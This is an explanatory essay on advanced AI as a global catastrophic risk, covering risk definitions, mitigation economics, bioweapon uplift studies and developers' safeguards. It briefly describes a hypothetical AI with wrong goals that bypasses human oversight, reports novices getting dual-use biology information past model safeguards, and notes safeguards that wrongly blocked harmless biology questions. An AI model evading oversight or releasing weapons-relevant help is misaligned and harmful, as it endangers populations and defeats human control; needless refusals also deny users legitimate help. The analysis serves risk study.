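# Advanced AI as a global catastrophic risk, and what public health bodies have done about it

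## The claim and the background it needs

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that does research and advocacy on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with more than 300 signatures, according to Bove (2023) in *Fortune*. The signatories, who included scientists, company heads and public figures, held that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of human extinction by AI, as it should with other threats to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The statement is the best-known expression of a wider view that advanced AI is a global catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause severe harm on a global scale. Advanced AI here refers to the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow.

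The statement got most of its influence from the people who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta, another large developer, did not sign. Other signatories included professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. None of the first fifty people on the Center's page lists a post at a public health body, an organisation whose job is to protect the health of populations. Bill Gates, a major funder of global health, is listed under his private office, Gates Ventures.

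The sentence contains no argument, no explanation of how AI might kill everyone, and no probability, date or policy. This is because, according to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to make that easier and to show how many experts shared the concern. Their announcement on a discussion forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the aim as bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can hold in public without ridicule. The Statement is therefore good evidence of what informed people were ready to sign in 2023, but rather weak evidence about AI. It also doesn't rank the three dangers as equals. A signatory could think nuclear war ten times more likely than an AI catastrophe and still sign in good conscience, though the Center's own press release blurred this with a headline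 that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) agreed that AI brought new risks, perhaps including a higher chance that some future system would wipe out humanity, but replied that this did not make extinction a global priority. They thought the statement's wording suggested a rogue machine and left out people who use AI recklessly or maliciously, who could do the same damage sooner. They also thought most signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, in which case harms already under way should come first. The complaint about wording is fair, although in the press release Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named malicious use among the immediate risks. The point about urgency depends on how far off the dangerous systems are, and AI has advanced a lot since May 2023.

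A different objection comes from inside medicine. Armitage (2026), in *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, accepted by *BMJ Global Health*, complains that global catastrophic and existential risks remain "largely outside mainstream public health activities". An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential Risk Studies is the academic field that treats all these dangers as one class of problem. Armitage divides them into exogenous risks, which come from outside human society, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and endogenous risks, which arise within it, such as nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and advanced AI. Pandemics are already central to the work of public health bodies, so the complaint can only apply to the other risks, of which AI is the newest.

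### What kind of AI is at issue

A general-purpose model starts as a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected computing units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text, images or sound, much of it from the internet. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has learned grammar, facts, some programming and much else that helps with prediction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands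 of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on selected examples and then applying reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more common. An automatic test can replace the person when the result can be checked, as in mathematics or programming. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This uses more computing power each time the model answers and helps most on hard problems.

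Developers reward the conduct they want from a model, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and hope that it acquires the disposition they had in mind. Misalignment occurs when this fails and an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, gives the example of a system that tries to control infectious disease by quarantining everybody. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, and the system involved may do exactly what its makers built it to do. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, which require neither a malicious user nor a misaligned system. They expect most real cases to involve more than one of these causes.

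An AI agent is a model with software around it that lets it act. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model drafts a plan and issues a command, such as opening a web page or running a program. The software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also lists handing work to other agents as something an agent can do. An agent can repeat this cycle for a long time with little or no human supervision. This matters for any argument about danger, because a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it, while an agent may carry out a bad decision with no person involved.

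The terms for how capable these systems are, or may become, cause more confusion. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or reading mammograms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds human ability across all kinds of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds the ablest humans at nearly all of them. Definitions of AGI differ. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues require human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", while the Singapore document's threshold is only "most cognitive work". A company could meet the looser standard well before the stricter one, so an announcement that AGI has arrived, or a forecast of when it will, means little without the definition.

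Today's leading models are not narrow, however far they may be from AGI. Armitage classes the language models of 2025 as narrow AI and describes them as unable to generalise beyond their specific task. That was doubtful when he wrote it, since the same model could already draft a discharge summary, write software and sit a law examination. Dividing AI into narrow AI and AGI also attributes all of the catastrophic danger to a hypothetical future machine and treats today's general-purpose systems as ordinary clinical tools.

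Those systems have advanced so fast that careful summaries can be out of date within months. According to the international report of February 2026, most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day the organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, and its mathematical library endorsed the result, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Two findings in the Singapore document of July 2026 bear more directly on catastrophe than mathematical skill does. Bengio and colleagues report there that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found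 in some critical software by over 1,000 percent, and that several developers' tests no longer ruled out a "high" risk of biological misuse. The biological finding does not show that anyone has built a weapon with AI, or could. The document also notes a persistent gap between what agents achieve on standard tests and what they do reliably in real work.

### Which organisations the complaint is about

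"Public health" covers many organisations with different powers, so a charge of neglect means something different for each. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, issues technical guidance, coordinates the response to outbreaks and can declare an international health emergency. It cannot give orders to governments, let alone AI companies. Its member states decide its priorities and budget, so a new area of work needs their approval.

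National health agencies, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the United States and the UK Health Security Agency, have laboratories, staff and closer ties to lawmakers. Many countries also run public health intelligence teams, which collect and assess early reports of threats. *Mapping the global public health intelligence landscape*, a survey of such teams across several regions, recommends an "all-hazards" approach, in which a team watches for any danger to health, whatever its origin. This would include AI. But the survey also notes that specialised institutions often manage particular dangers, such as nuclear risks. So a health agency that says nothing about AI may simply assume that a technology ministry or a dedicated AI institute is handling the risk.

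Professional associations and journals have no formal responsibility for populations and have much more freedom. An association can speak for its members or campaign on a single cause, as International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War did before it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Journals publish research and occasionally campaign. BioEdge's *Hundreds of medical journals call for climate change policies to protect health* reports that more than 230 journals, including *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, ran a joint editorial on global warming before the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow. An editorial takes little effort and commits no government to anything, so journals have less excuse than WHO for silence, and their attention is weaker evidence that health bodies are acting.

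### Four claims in one

Calling advanced AI an endogenous global catastrophic risk that public health bodies have ignored involves four claims. Each needs different evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

- AI could cause a global catastrophe. Thresholds for that term run from 10 million deaths to a tenth of humanity, so the claim asks for much less than the Statement, whose subject was extinction. Somebody who finds human extinction by AI far-fetched may still believe that a terrorist with AI's help could start a pandemic that kills tens of millions.

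- The risk is endogenous. In the plain sense this is hard to deny, because people design, build and sell the systems. Even Lazar and colleagues, who rejected the Statement, think that the future of AI may lie within collective control to a greater degree than that of pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The dispute is over what follows, and in particular whether a danger of human making is any easier to prevent when companies and states compete to build its source.

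- The risk is a public health matter. Mass death harms health by definition, but so do wars and financial crashes, and few people want health agencies to run armies or central banks. The claim needs some further reason: a legal mandate, say, or knowledge that other institutions lack.

- Public health bodies have ignored it. This is stronger than Armitage's own wording, "largely outside", which a handful of exceptions would not refute. The result also depends on what counts as attention. Medical authors have written a good deal about biased algorithms, unsafe clinical advice and breaches of privacy, and all of that concerns AI as a tool of health care. The relevant evidence is work on advanced AI as a danger to whole populations, and WHO, the national agencies, the associations and the journals may each have a different record.

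## What "global catastrophic" and "endogenous" mean

Researchers disagree about what "global catastrophic" and "endogenous" mean, so whether advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, and whether that risk is endogenous, depends partly on the definitions used. An AI disaster that killed 20 million people would be a global catastrophe under the most common definition but would fall about 800 million deaths short of the threshold in the main alternative.

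### How much harm is enough

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) defines the term loosely, using two markers. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, as a major earthquake might, is too small to count. One that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage is clearly large enough, even if some region escapes unharmed. The book leaves everything in between undecided. Later writers tend to quote 10 million deaths as a minimum, although a smaller toll could also qualify.

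Because this definition uses "or", a financial crash that destroyed $10 trillion and killed nobody would qualify, so a global catastrophe is not necessarily a health emergency. "Global" also refers more to the size of the harm than to how widely it spreads. The editors' list of past global catastrophes includes the An Shi and Taiping rebellions, both Chinese civil wars, and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

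*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, written by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, sets a much higher threshold. Its definition, as quoted by ScienceAlert, covers "events or processes" that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". A tenth is now more than 800 million people. A percentage has the advantage of rising with the population, whereas the 2008 threshold of 10 million deaths becomes easier to reach as the population grows, even if the world gets no more dangerous. World population has more than quadrupled since 1918, so 10 million deaths are a much smaller share of humanity now than they were then.

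In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) call both figures arbitrary, though they adopt the 10 percent figure themselves. They also describe alternatives. Baum and Handoh proposed in 2014 that a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the whole human system and leaves it in a much worse state. This is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows how much the system can take until it fails. Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2022 a loss of at least a quarter of humanity, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, within years or decades. They chose the high figure to set apart unprecedented disasters. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets no death toll and refers to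 "significant harm to human civilization", which leaves officials a great deal of discretion.

A risk is existential if humanity could never recover from it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined such a risk as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from them. By the same logic, a tyranny that killed comparatively few people could be existential if it ruled the whole world and never ended.

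*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of what could cause human extinction and how likely it is, reports an objection by Cremer and Kemp to the word "potential". They argue that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future owes a lot to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, and that most people alive would not share it. The objection has some force, and a health agency in particular would struggle to defend a policy on such grounds. It doesn't apply to the other half of the definition, extinction, which people can oppose without a theory of human potential.

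The 10 million threshold is the sensible one to use when claiming that AI belongs on a list with pandemics and nuclear war. Sundaram and Mani describe the 2008 definition as the most widely used in the field, and it keeps the claim modest enough to examine. But evidence that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 is not evidence that it could cause human extinction, so anyone who has shown only the first should not argue from the stakes of the second.

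### Testing the thresholds

COVID-19 meets the 2008 definition, on both deaths and cost, but falls far short of the threshold of a tenth of humanity. WHO estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. McLaughlin and Beck (2025), in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, use a higher estimate of 18.2 million for the same two years, along with a cost of $16 trillion for the United States alone, and also conclude that the pandemic meets the 2008 definition. But 15 million people are about 0.2 percent of humanity, so the pandemic would have had to be about fifty times deadlier to kill a tenth.

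The 1918 influenza also passes one test and fails the other. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins estimate that it killed 1 to 5 percent of the world's population, and Sundaram and Mani calculate that even the highest estimate, 100 million deaths, is only 5.4 percent. The Black Death is the usual example of a pandemic that did pass 10 percent. A HuffPost article about the 2016 report says it killed about one in six people worldwide. Sundaram and Mani cite estimates of more than half, which looks more like the toll in the worst-hit places than worldwide, but both figures are above 10 percent.

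Lists of global catastrophic risks usually include pandemics, even though few have ever killed a tenth of humanity, because a risk depends on what could happen as well as what has happened. COVID-19 was one of many possible pandemics, some of them far worse. Someone who uses the 10 percent threshold can therefore deny that COVID-19 was a global catastrophe and still call pandemics a global catastrophic risk. Similarly, a run of small AI accidents would neither establish nor refute the claim that a very large one is possible.

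The death toll of a nuclear war depends heavily on smoke. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sun for years, causing harvests to fail and famine to follow. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) describes a model in which 4,000 warheads release 150 million tonnes of smoke and the planet cools by 8 degrees for four to five years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates by Xia and colleagues that a war between India and Pakistan would kill over 2 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion, well over half. Reisner and colleagues, a rival modelling team, expect less soot to form and spread, and milder effects. If they are right, a large nuclear war would still very probably kill more than 10 million people, but it is unclear whether it would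 kill a tenth of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

Tobacco is the hardest case to classify. It kills millions of people every year, passing 10 million deaths within a few years, yet it is missing from the 2008 list. One reason is that most definitions cover events, and Sundaram and Mani specify "unusual" ones. Smoking deaths occur at a steady rate that statisticians can predict a year ahead, so they are closer to a burden than to a risk. But Bostrom and Cirkovic do list Stalinist totalitarianism and the famines of British India, neither of which was a single event, and they admit that the list depends on how one classifies "chronic conditions". Their chart of risks also includes ageing, with a question mark. The 2016 definition covers "processes" as well as events, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026)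 applies its looser term, "global risk", to an "event or condition".

Tobacco is therefore excluded mainly by convention. This convention is a drawback when assessing AI because it can leave out predicted harms, such as mass unemployment, that would build up over years without a sudden disaster. It may also help explain why public health bodies have found the category unfamiliar, since much of their work deals with steady causes of death like smoking.

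### Inside or outside human society

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, like Armitage, divide risks into exogenous ones, which come from outside human society, and endogenous ones, which come from within it. Their exogenous group also includes exploding stars and flood basalts (lava flows that last for hundreds of thousands of years), and their endogenous group also includes physics experiments and technologies not yet invented. They define endogenous threats as those "caused or closely linked to human activity", which is broad enough to include diseases that nobody designed.

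"Exogenous" and "endogenous" are more useful as descriptions of what determines whether a disaster happens, while "natural" and "anthropogenic" (made by people) describe where the harmful thing came from. Many writers treat the two pairs as equivalent. A virus that evolved in bats is natural and a warhead is anthropogenic, but a pandemic caused by that natural virus is largely endogenous, because its likelihood depends a lot on how people live. An asteroid impact is exogenous because how people live has no effect on the asteroid's path.

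A natural virus can pass from a caged animal to a trader at a market. The chance of this happening depends on which animals people sell and how far they push into forests, and the chance that the virus then spreads depends on how much people travel. The same virus could also escape from a laboratory freezer in an accident caused entirely by people, and an attacker could release either a natural strain or an engineered one. Classifying these cases by the origin of the organism would make some natural and others anthropogenic. All of them are endogenous, because that term refers to what causes the disaster, and human activity contributes to each. The market case is less purely endogenous than the others, since viruses would sometimes jump to people however carefully everyone behaved.

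How pandemics are classified affects what people think they can do about them. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2020 survey grouped them with asteroids and supervolcanoes as natural catastrophes, which people mostly cannot prevent and can only make less severe. Yet its foreword links the growing danger of pandemics to human disruption of biodiversity, close contact with animals that carry viruses, and intensive travel. McLaughlin and Beck, who base their table partly on the 2008 book, list pandemics among the unintended consequences of human activity and bioterrorism among hostile acts. Under either classification a government has reason to stockpile vaccines, but McLaughlin and Beck's also gives it reason to regulate wildlife markets and laboratories.

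Climate change begins as an endogenous risk but may become less so. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) attributes nearly all the warming since the middle of the twentieth century to human emissions of greenhouse gases. Past certain tipping points, however, melting ice, thawing permafrost and dying forests speed up the change by themselves, so warming could continue even if people stopped all emissions. A risk can therefore be endogenous in origin and later move beyond the control of the people who created it, as in the scenario where humans lose control of an AI system.

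Advanced AI is an entirely endogenous risk, with no natural background rate, but only a small number of companies in a few countries build the systems. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note the complaint that people everywhere bear the risks of nuclear arsenals and advanced AI, while responsibility for producing those risks lies mainly with some countries of the Global North. For a health ministry in a country with no AI developer, the danger comes from outside in nearly every practical respect. The ministry can prepare and press other governments to act, but there is no domestic AI development to stop.

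Specialists differ about how much of AI belongs on the list of global catastrophic risks. In 2020 the Global Challenges Foundation published a chapter on artificial intelligence in general, as an emerging risk. Its 2026 survey covers AI only in military decision-making. In *Forward*, the survey's foreword, Orback (2026) counts the military use of AI as a man-made risk, along with climate change and weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 survey also has no chapter on pandemics.

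### What follows from calling a risk endogenous

*Homo sapiens* has survived the threat of asteroids and volcanoes for about 200,000 years. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this record to set an upper limit on the rate of human extinction from natural causes. If the chance of extinction in any one year is *p*, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*, or roughly e^(−*pT*). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have less than one chance in a million of surviving 200,000 years, so the true natural risk is almost certainly lower.

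The record of the whole genus *Homo*, around two million years, gives a tighter limit, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report as below 1 in 870,000 a year. This limit is less secure, because at exactly that rate the genus would still have about a one in ten chance of lasting two million years. That chance is too high to rule the rate out.

There are reasons to be a little wary of both numbers. Bostrom and Cirkovic warn of observation selection effects. Only a surviving species can make the calculation, so it will find an unbroken record of survival however high the risk was. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a different concern from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk. Early humans did not depend on the fragile systems of a modern civilisation, so their survival is weaker evidence about ours. For example, an eruption that hunter-gatherers could escape on foot might cut off food to a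 city of twenty million.

This reasoning does not carry over to new technology. The world has gone about eighty years without a large nuclear war, which by the same one in ten standard rules out only yearly risks above roughly 3 percent. AI agents that can carry out long tasks alone have a record of a few years, and it comes from weaker systems than the ones that worry people.

Bostrom thought there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from comets and asteroids. He considers the first atomic bomb test to be the first man-made existential risk, because some people feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people have to base decisions on what they know at the time. AI could pose a risk in this sense even if people later learned that a catastrophe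 had never been possible.

The more hopeful consequence is that people can prevent an endogenous disaster at its source, for example by not building a weapon, whereas they cannot stop a supernova. But the history of asteroid monitoring suggests that endogenous risks are not easier to deal with. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, and the chance that one of that size hits Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. Nobody had a reason to oppose the search, because nobody profits from asteroids, but the owners of nuclear weapons and AI models want them and so have a reason to oppose limits on them.

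The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture that the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh gave that May, explains why those owners and their governments are likely to spend too little on safety. Leigh treats the probability of extinction as a function that rises with *A*, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with *D*, the stock of defences. Mitigation can slow the growth of *A* or add to *D*, but whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. In economists' terms, the marginal social benefit exceeds the marginal private benefit, so everybody buys too little mitigation.

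Leigh gives five reasons for the gap. People not yet born have the most to lose, and they cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. Safety work in one country protects all the others, so each government has reason to wait for another to fund it. A company that makes a model more capable gains profit or a strategic advantage, while much of the value of a better safeguard goes to others, including its rivals. The odds are uncertain enough for officials to underestimate them. Finally, a politician who prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to.

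Only the point about companies concerns the risk being endogenous. The other obstacles (unborn generations, free-riding governments, uncertain odds and invisible success) would hold back defence against asteroids just as much. AI differs because firms and states gain from work that increases the danger, though this is truer of some dangers than others. A developer whose model doesn't follow instructions will lose customers, so it has a selfish reason to fix the problem. The incentive to prevent a rare disaster is much weaker when customers cannot see it coming and no company could afford to pay for the damage. Leigh also cites a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which new technology raises risk directly but also supplies more resources for protection, so faster growth could raise or lower the overall risk.

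How much to spend on reducing AI risk depends less on the value placed on future generations than one might expect. Economists infer the value of a small reduction in risk from what people would pay for it. Someone who would pay $5,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death values a "statistical life" at $5 million. Jones (2025), whose work the Australian Treasury lecture summarises, applied this method to AI. Some versions of his model justify spending 1 percent of GDP every year on reducing existential risk, even with no weight on future generations, and his baseline version justifies more than 8 percent. These results depend on the assumed probability of disaster and on how much the spending would reduce it, and nobody knows either very well. If they are even roughly right, people alive today are spending too little, given the value they place on their own lives.

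### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

How much harm a danger does depends only partly on its source. Disaster researchers distinguish between the hazard, which is what can do harm; exposure, which is the people and systems within its reach; and vulnerability, which is how badly they suffer when it reaches them. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard with no exposure, while the death toll from one under a city depends heavily on how the houses were built. Sundaram and Mani give a simple version of the standard equation, hazard × vulnerability = risk, which has no separate term for exposure.

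Because the terms multiply, a moderate hazard can do enormous damage where vulnerability is high. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 study by Mani and colleagues, who argued that an eruption well below supervolcano scale could have global effects if it struck near a cluster of shipping lanes and submarine cables. They also describe an example from Avin and colleagues, in which an asteroid impact becomes a catastrophe only if people lack the technology to stop it, dust spreads over a large area, and the darkness disrupts food production. If any of these conditions is missing, far fewer people die. So the hazard can be entirely exogenous while the size of the disaster depends largely on human choices.

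AI can be any of the terms in the equation. It is the hazard itself in the scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins call the most discussed and the most directly linked to extinction. In that scenario, a highly capable system with the wrong goals bypasses human oversight and alters the environment on a large scale, regardless of whether people survive. In two other scenarios, AI worsens existing hazards. It could make warfare more destructive or help a military crisis escalate, and it could speed up sciences such as biology beyond people's ability to understand and govern the results.

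Exposure and vulnerability deserve more attention than they get. If hospitals, power grids and food distributors all come to rely on a few models, one fault or successful attack could affect them all at once. Staff who are no longer used to working without the software will cope worse. AI can also reduce vulnerability, for instance by speeding up vaccine design, though the Australian Treasury lecture warns that better modelling also helps people design pathogens.

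Public health bodies are more used to reducing exposure and vulnerability than to controlling the source of a hazard. Quarantine reduces exposure to a virus and vaccination reduces vulnerability to it, and neither requires control over where the virus came from. Similarly, a health agency with no influence over how companies train their models could still help reduce the number of people an AI-related disaster would kill.

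Overlap between hazards makes their risks harder to estimate. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, one researcher will attribute the deaths to AI and another to biology. Anyone who adds separate estimates for the two can count the same disaster twice or miss it altogether.

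## The argument from misuse: AI, pandemics and war

The argument that people could use AI to cause a global catastrophe has five premises:

1. Some weapons can kill on a global scale.
2. Most people don't know how to make them, and this ignorance is one of the things that protects everybody else.
3. AI can supply the missing expertise.
4. Somebody would use it to make such a weapon.
5. Defences would not contain the result.

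All five have to hold, so doubt about any of them carries over to the conclusion.

The least disputed claim is that such weapons exist. Nuclear arsenals could cause a global catastrophe, and past pandemics show what a pathogen can do. But nobody has caused a global catastrophe with a biological weapon, and most of the weapons within a terrorist's reach could not cause one. The argument about terrorists is mostly about biology because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while toxic chemicals and radioactive material harm people near where they are released. The argument applies poorly to nuclear bombs because a private group's main obstacle is getting the fissile material, which no language model can supply. AI affects nuclear danger through states that already have the weapons.

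### How much of the barrier is knowledge

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. Its attempts to make biological weapons caused no known casualties. The cult may have lacked the right experts, in which case a patient expert adviser would be useful to a successor. Or it may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire through laboratory work and find hard to put into words, in which case better advice might have made little difference.

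AI now does better than most specialists on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to solve problems in practical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Götting and colleagues, in which the leading model beat 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. Experts average about 22 percent on this test. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026, scored 58 percent. The experts' average is low partly because a question may have several correct statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all of them. The models are marked the same way, so the marking does not explain their lead.

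A high score does not show that a model would enable a person to do anything new, so researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have AI with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 biology novices hard problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who could not (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but this comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful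 uses, despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same generation in a real laboratory, and most of the advantage disappeared. The study randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

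The trial doesn't rule out an effect, because so few people succeeded in either group that it would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, the result was a surprise, because subject experts and practised forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish, against 12 percent of the others. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work properly.

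The contrast between the two studies is the best evidence for the objection that practical skill, materials and testing remain the bottleneck. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so a difference in the models is unlikely to explain it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that cites both, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. If anything, Hong and colleagues made the practical side too easy, because they supplied the equipment and materials and did not require participants to join the steps into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the supplies and complete the whole project in secret, and then find out whether the product worked.

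Trials of written attack plans have also found less help from AI than test scores might suggest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023. Plans made with the models did not differ significantly in viability from those made without them. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a larger trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants had some scientific training but no relevant degree. One group planned with a search engine, another with an unreleased model, and a third without the model on the first day before revising with it on the second. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from rated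 some of the AI-assisted instructions as equal to an expert's, but the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which cannot spread from person to person. The scenarios also involved as few as 100 casualties, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest common threshold for a global catastrophe.

These findings are reassuring about novices in 2025, but less so about people with some training, who are fewer but start much closer to the goal. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's tests are consistent with this. In September 2026, its reviewers found that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes made errors of scale and guessed at quantities, and that users who already knew the subject caught such mistakes more often. Practical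 laboratory work could also become less of an obstacle without any change in human skill. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once people connect models to tools that automate this work.

### When the developers strengthened their safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They include software that checks questions and answers in real time and blocks a narrow class of weapons-related information, and more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections. It said it acted early so that it could develop and test them before they became necessary.

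OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT agent, the first product it rated "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). The rating applies to a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* concedes that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this and describes the rating as a precaution. In August OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

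These decisions are weaker evidence of danger than the word "High" suggests, because they show only that each company could no longer comfortably assume its models were harmless. They do count against the view that worry about biology is only a publicity device, since strong safeguards cost a company money and annoy its customers. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, had switched users to a less capable model when they asked biology questions, many of which were harmless questions about symptoms or laboratory results. In August 2026, the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut these switches by about 85 percent.

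Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It passes the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold, while admitting that it was hard to be sure. The company judged that the model had not reached the higher one, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement among other reasons.

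Some of the evidence for that judgement is thin. Three months earlier, Anthropic had asked five teams of three non-specialists to plan a catastrophic biological attack with Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a defensive exercise on crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists beat all three teams with specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead. These samples are too small to settle much. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the September decision, pointed out that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's next model had not reached the higher threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have counted as reaching it.

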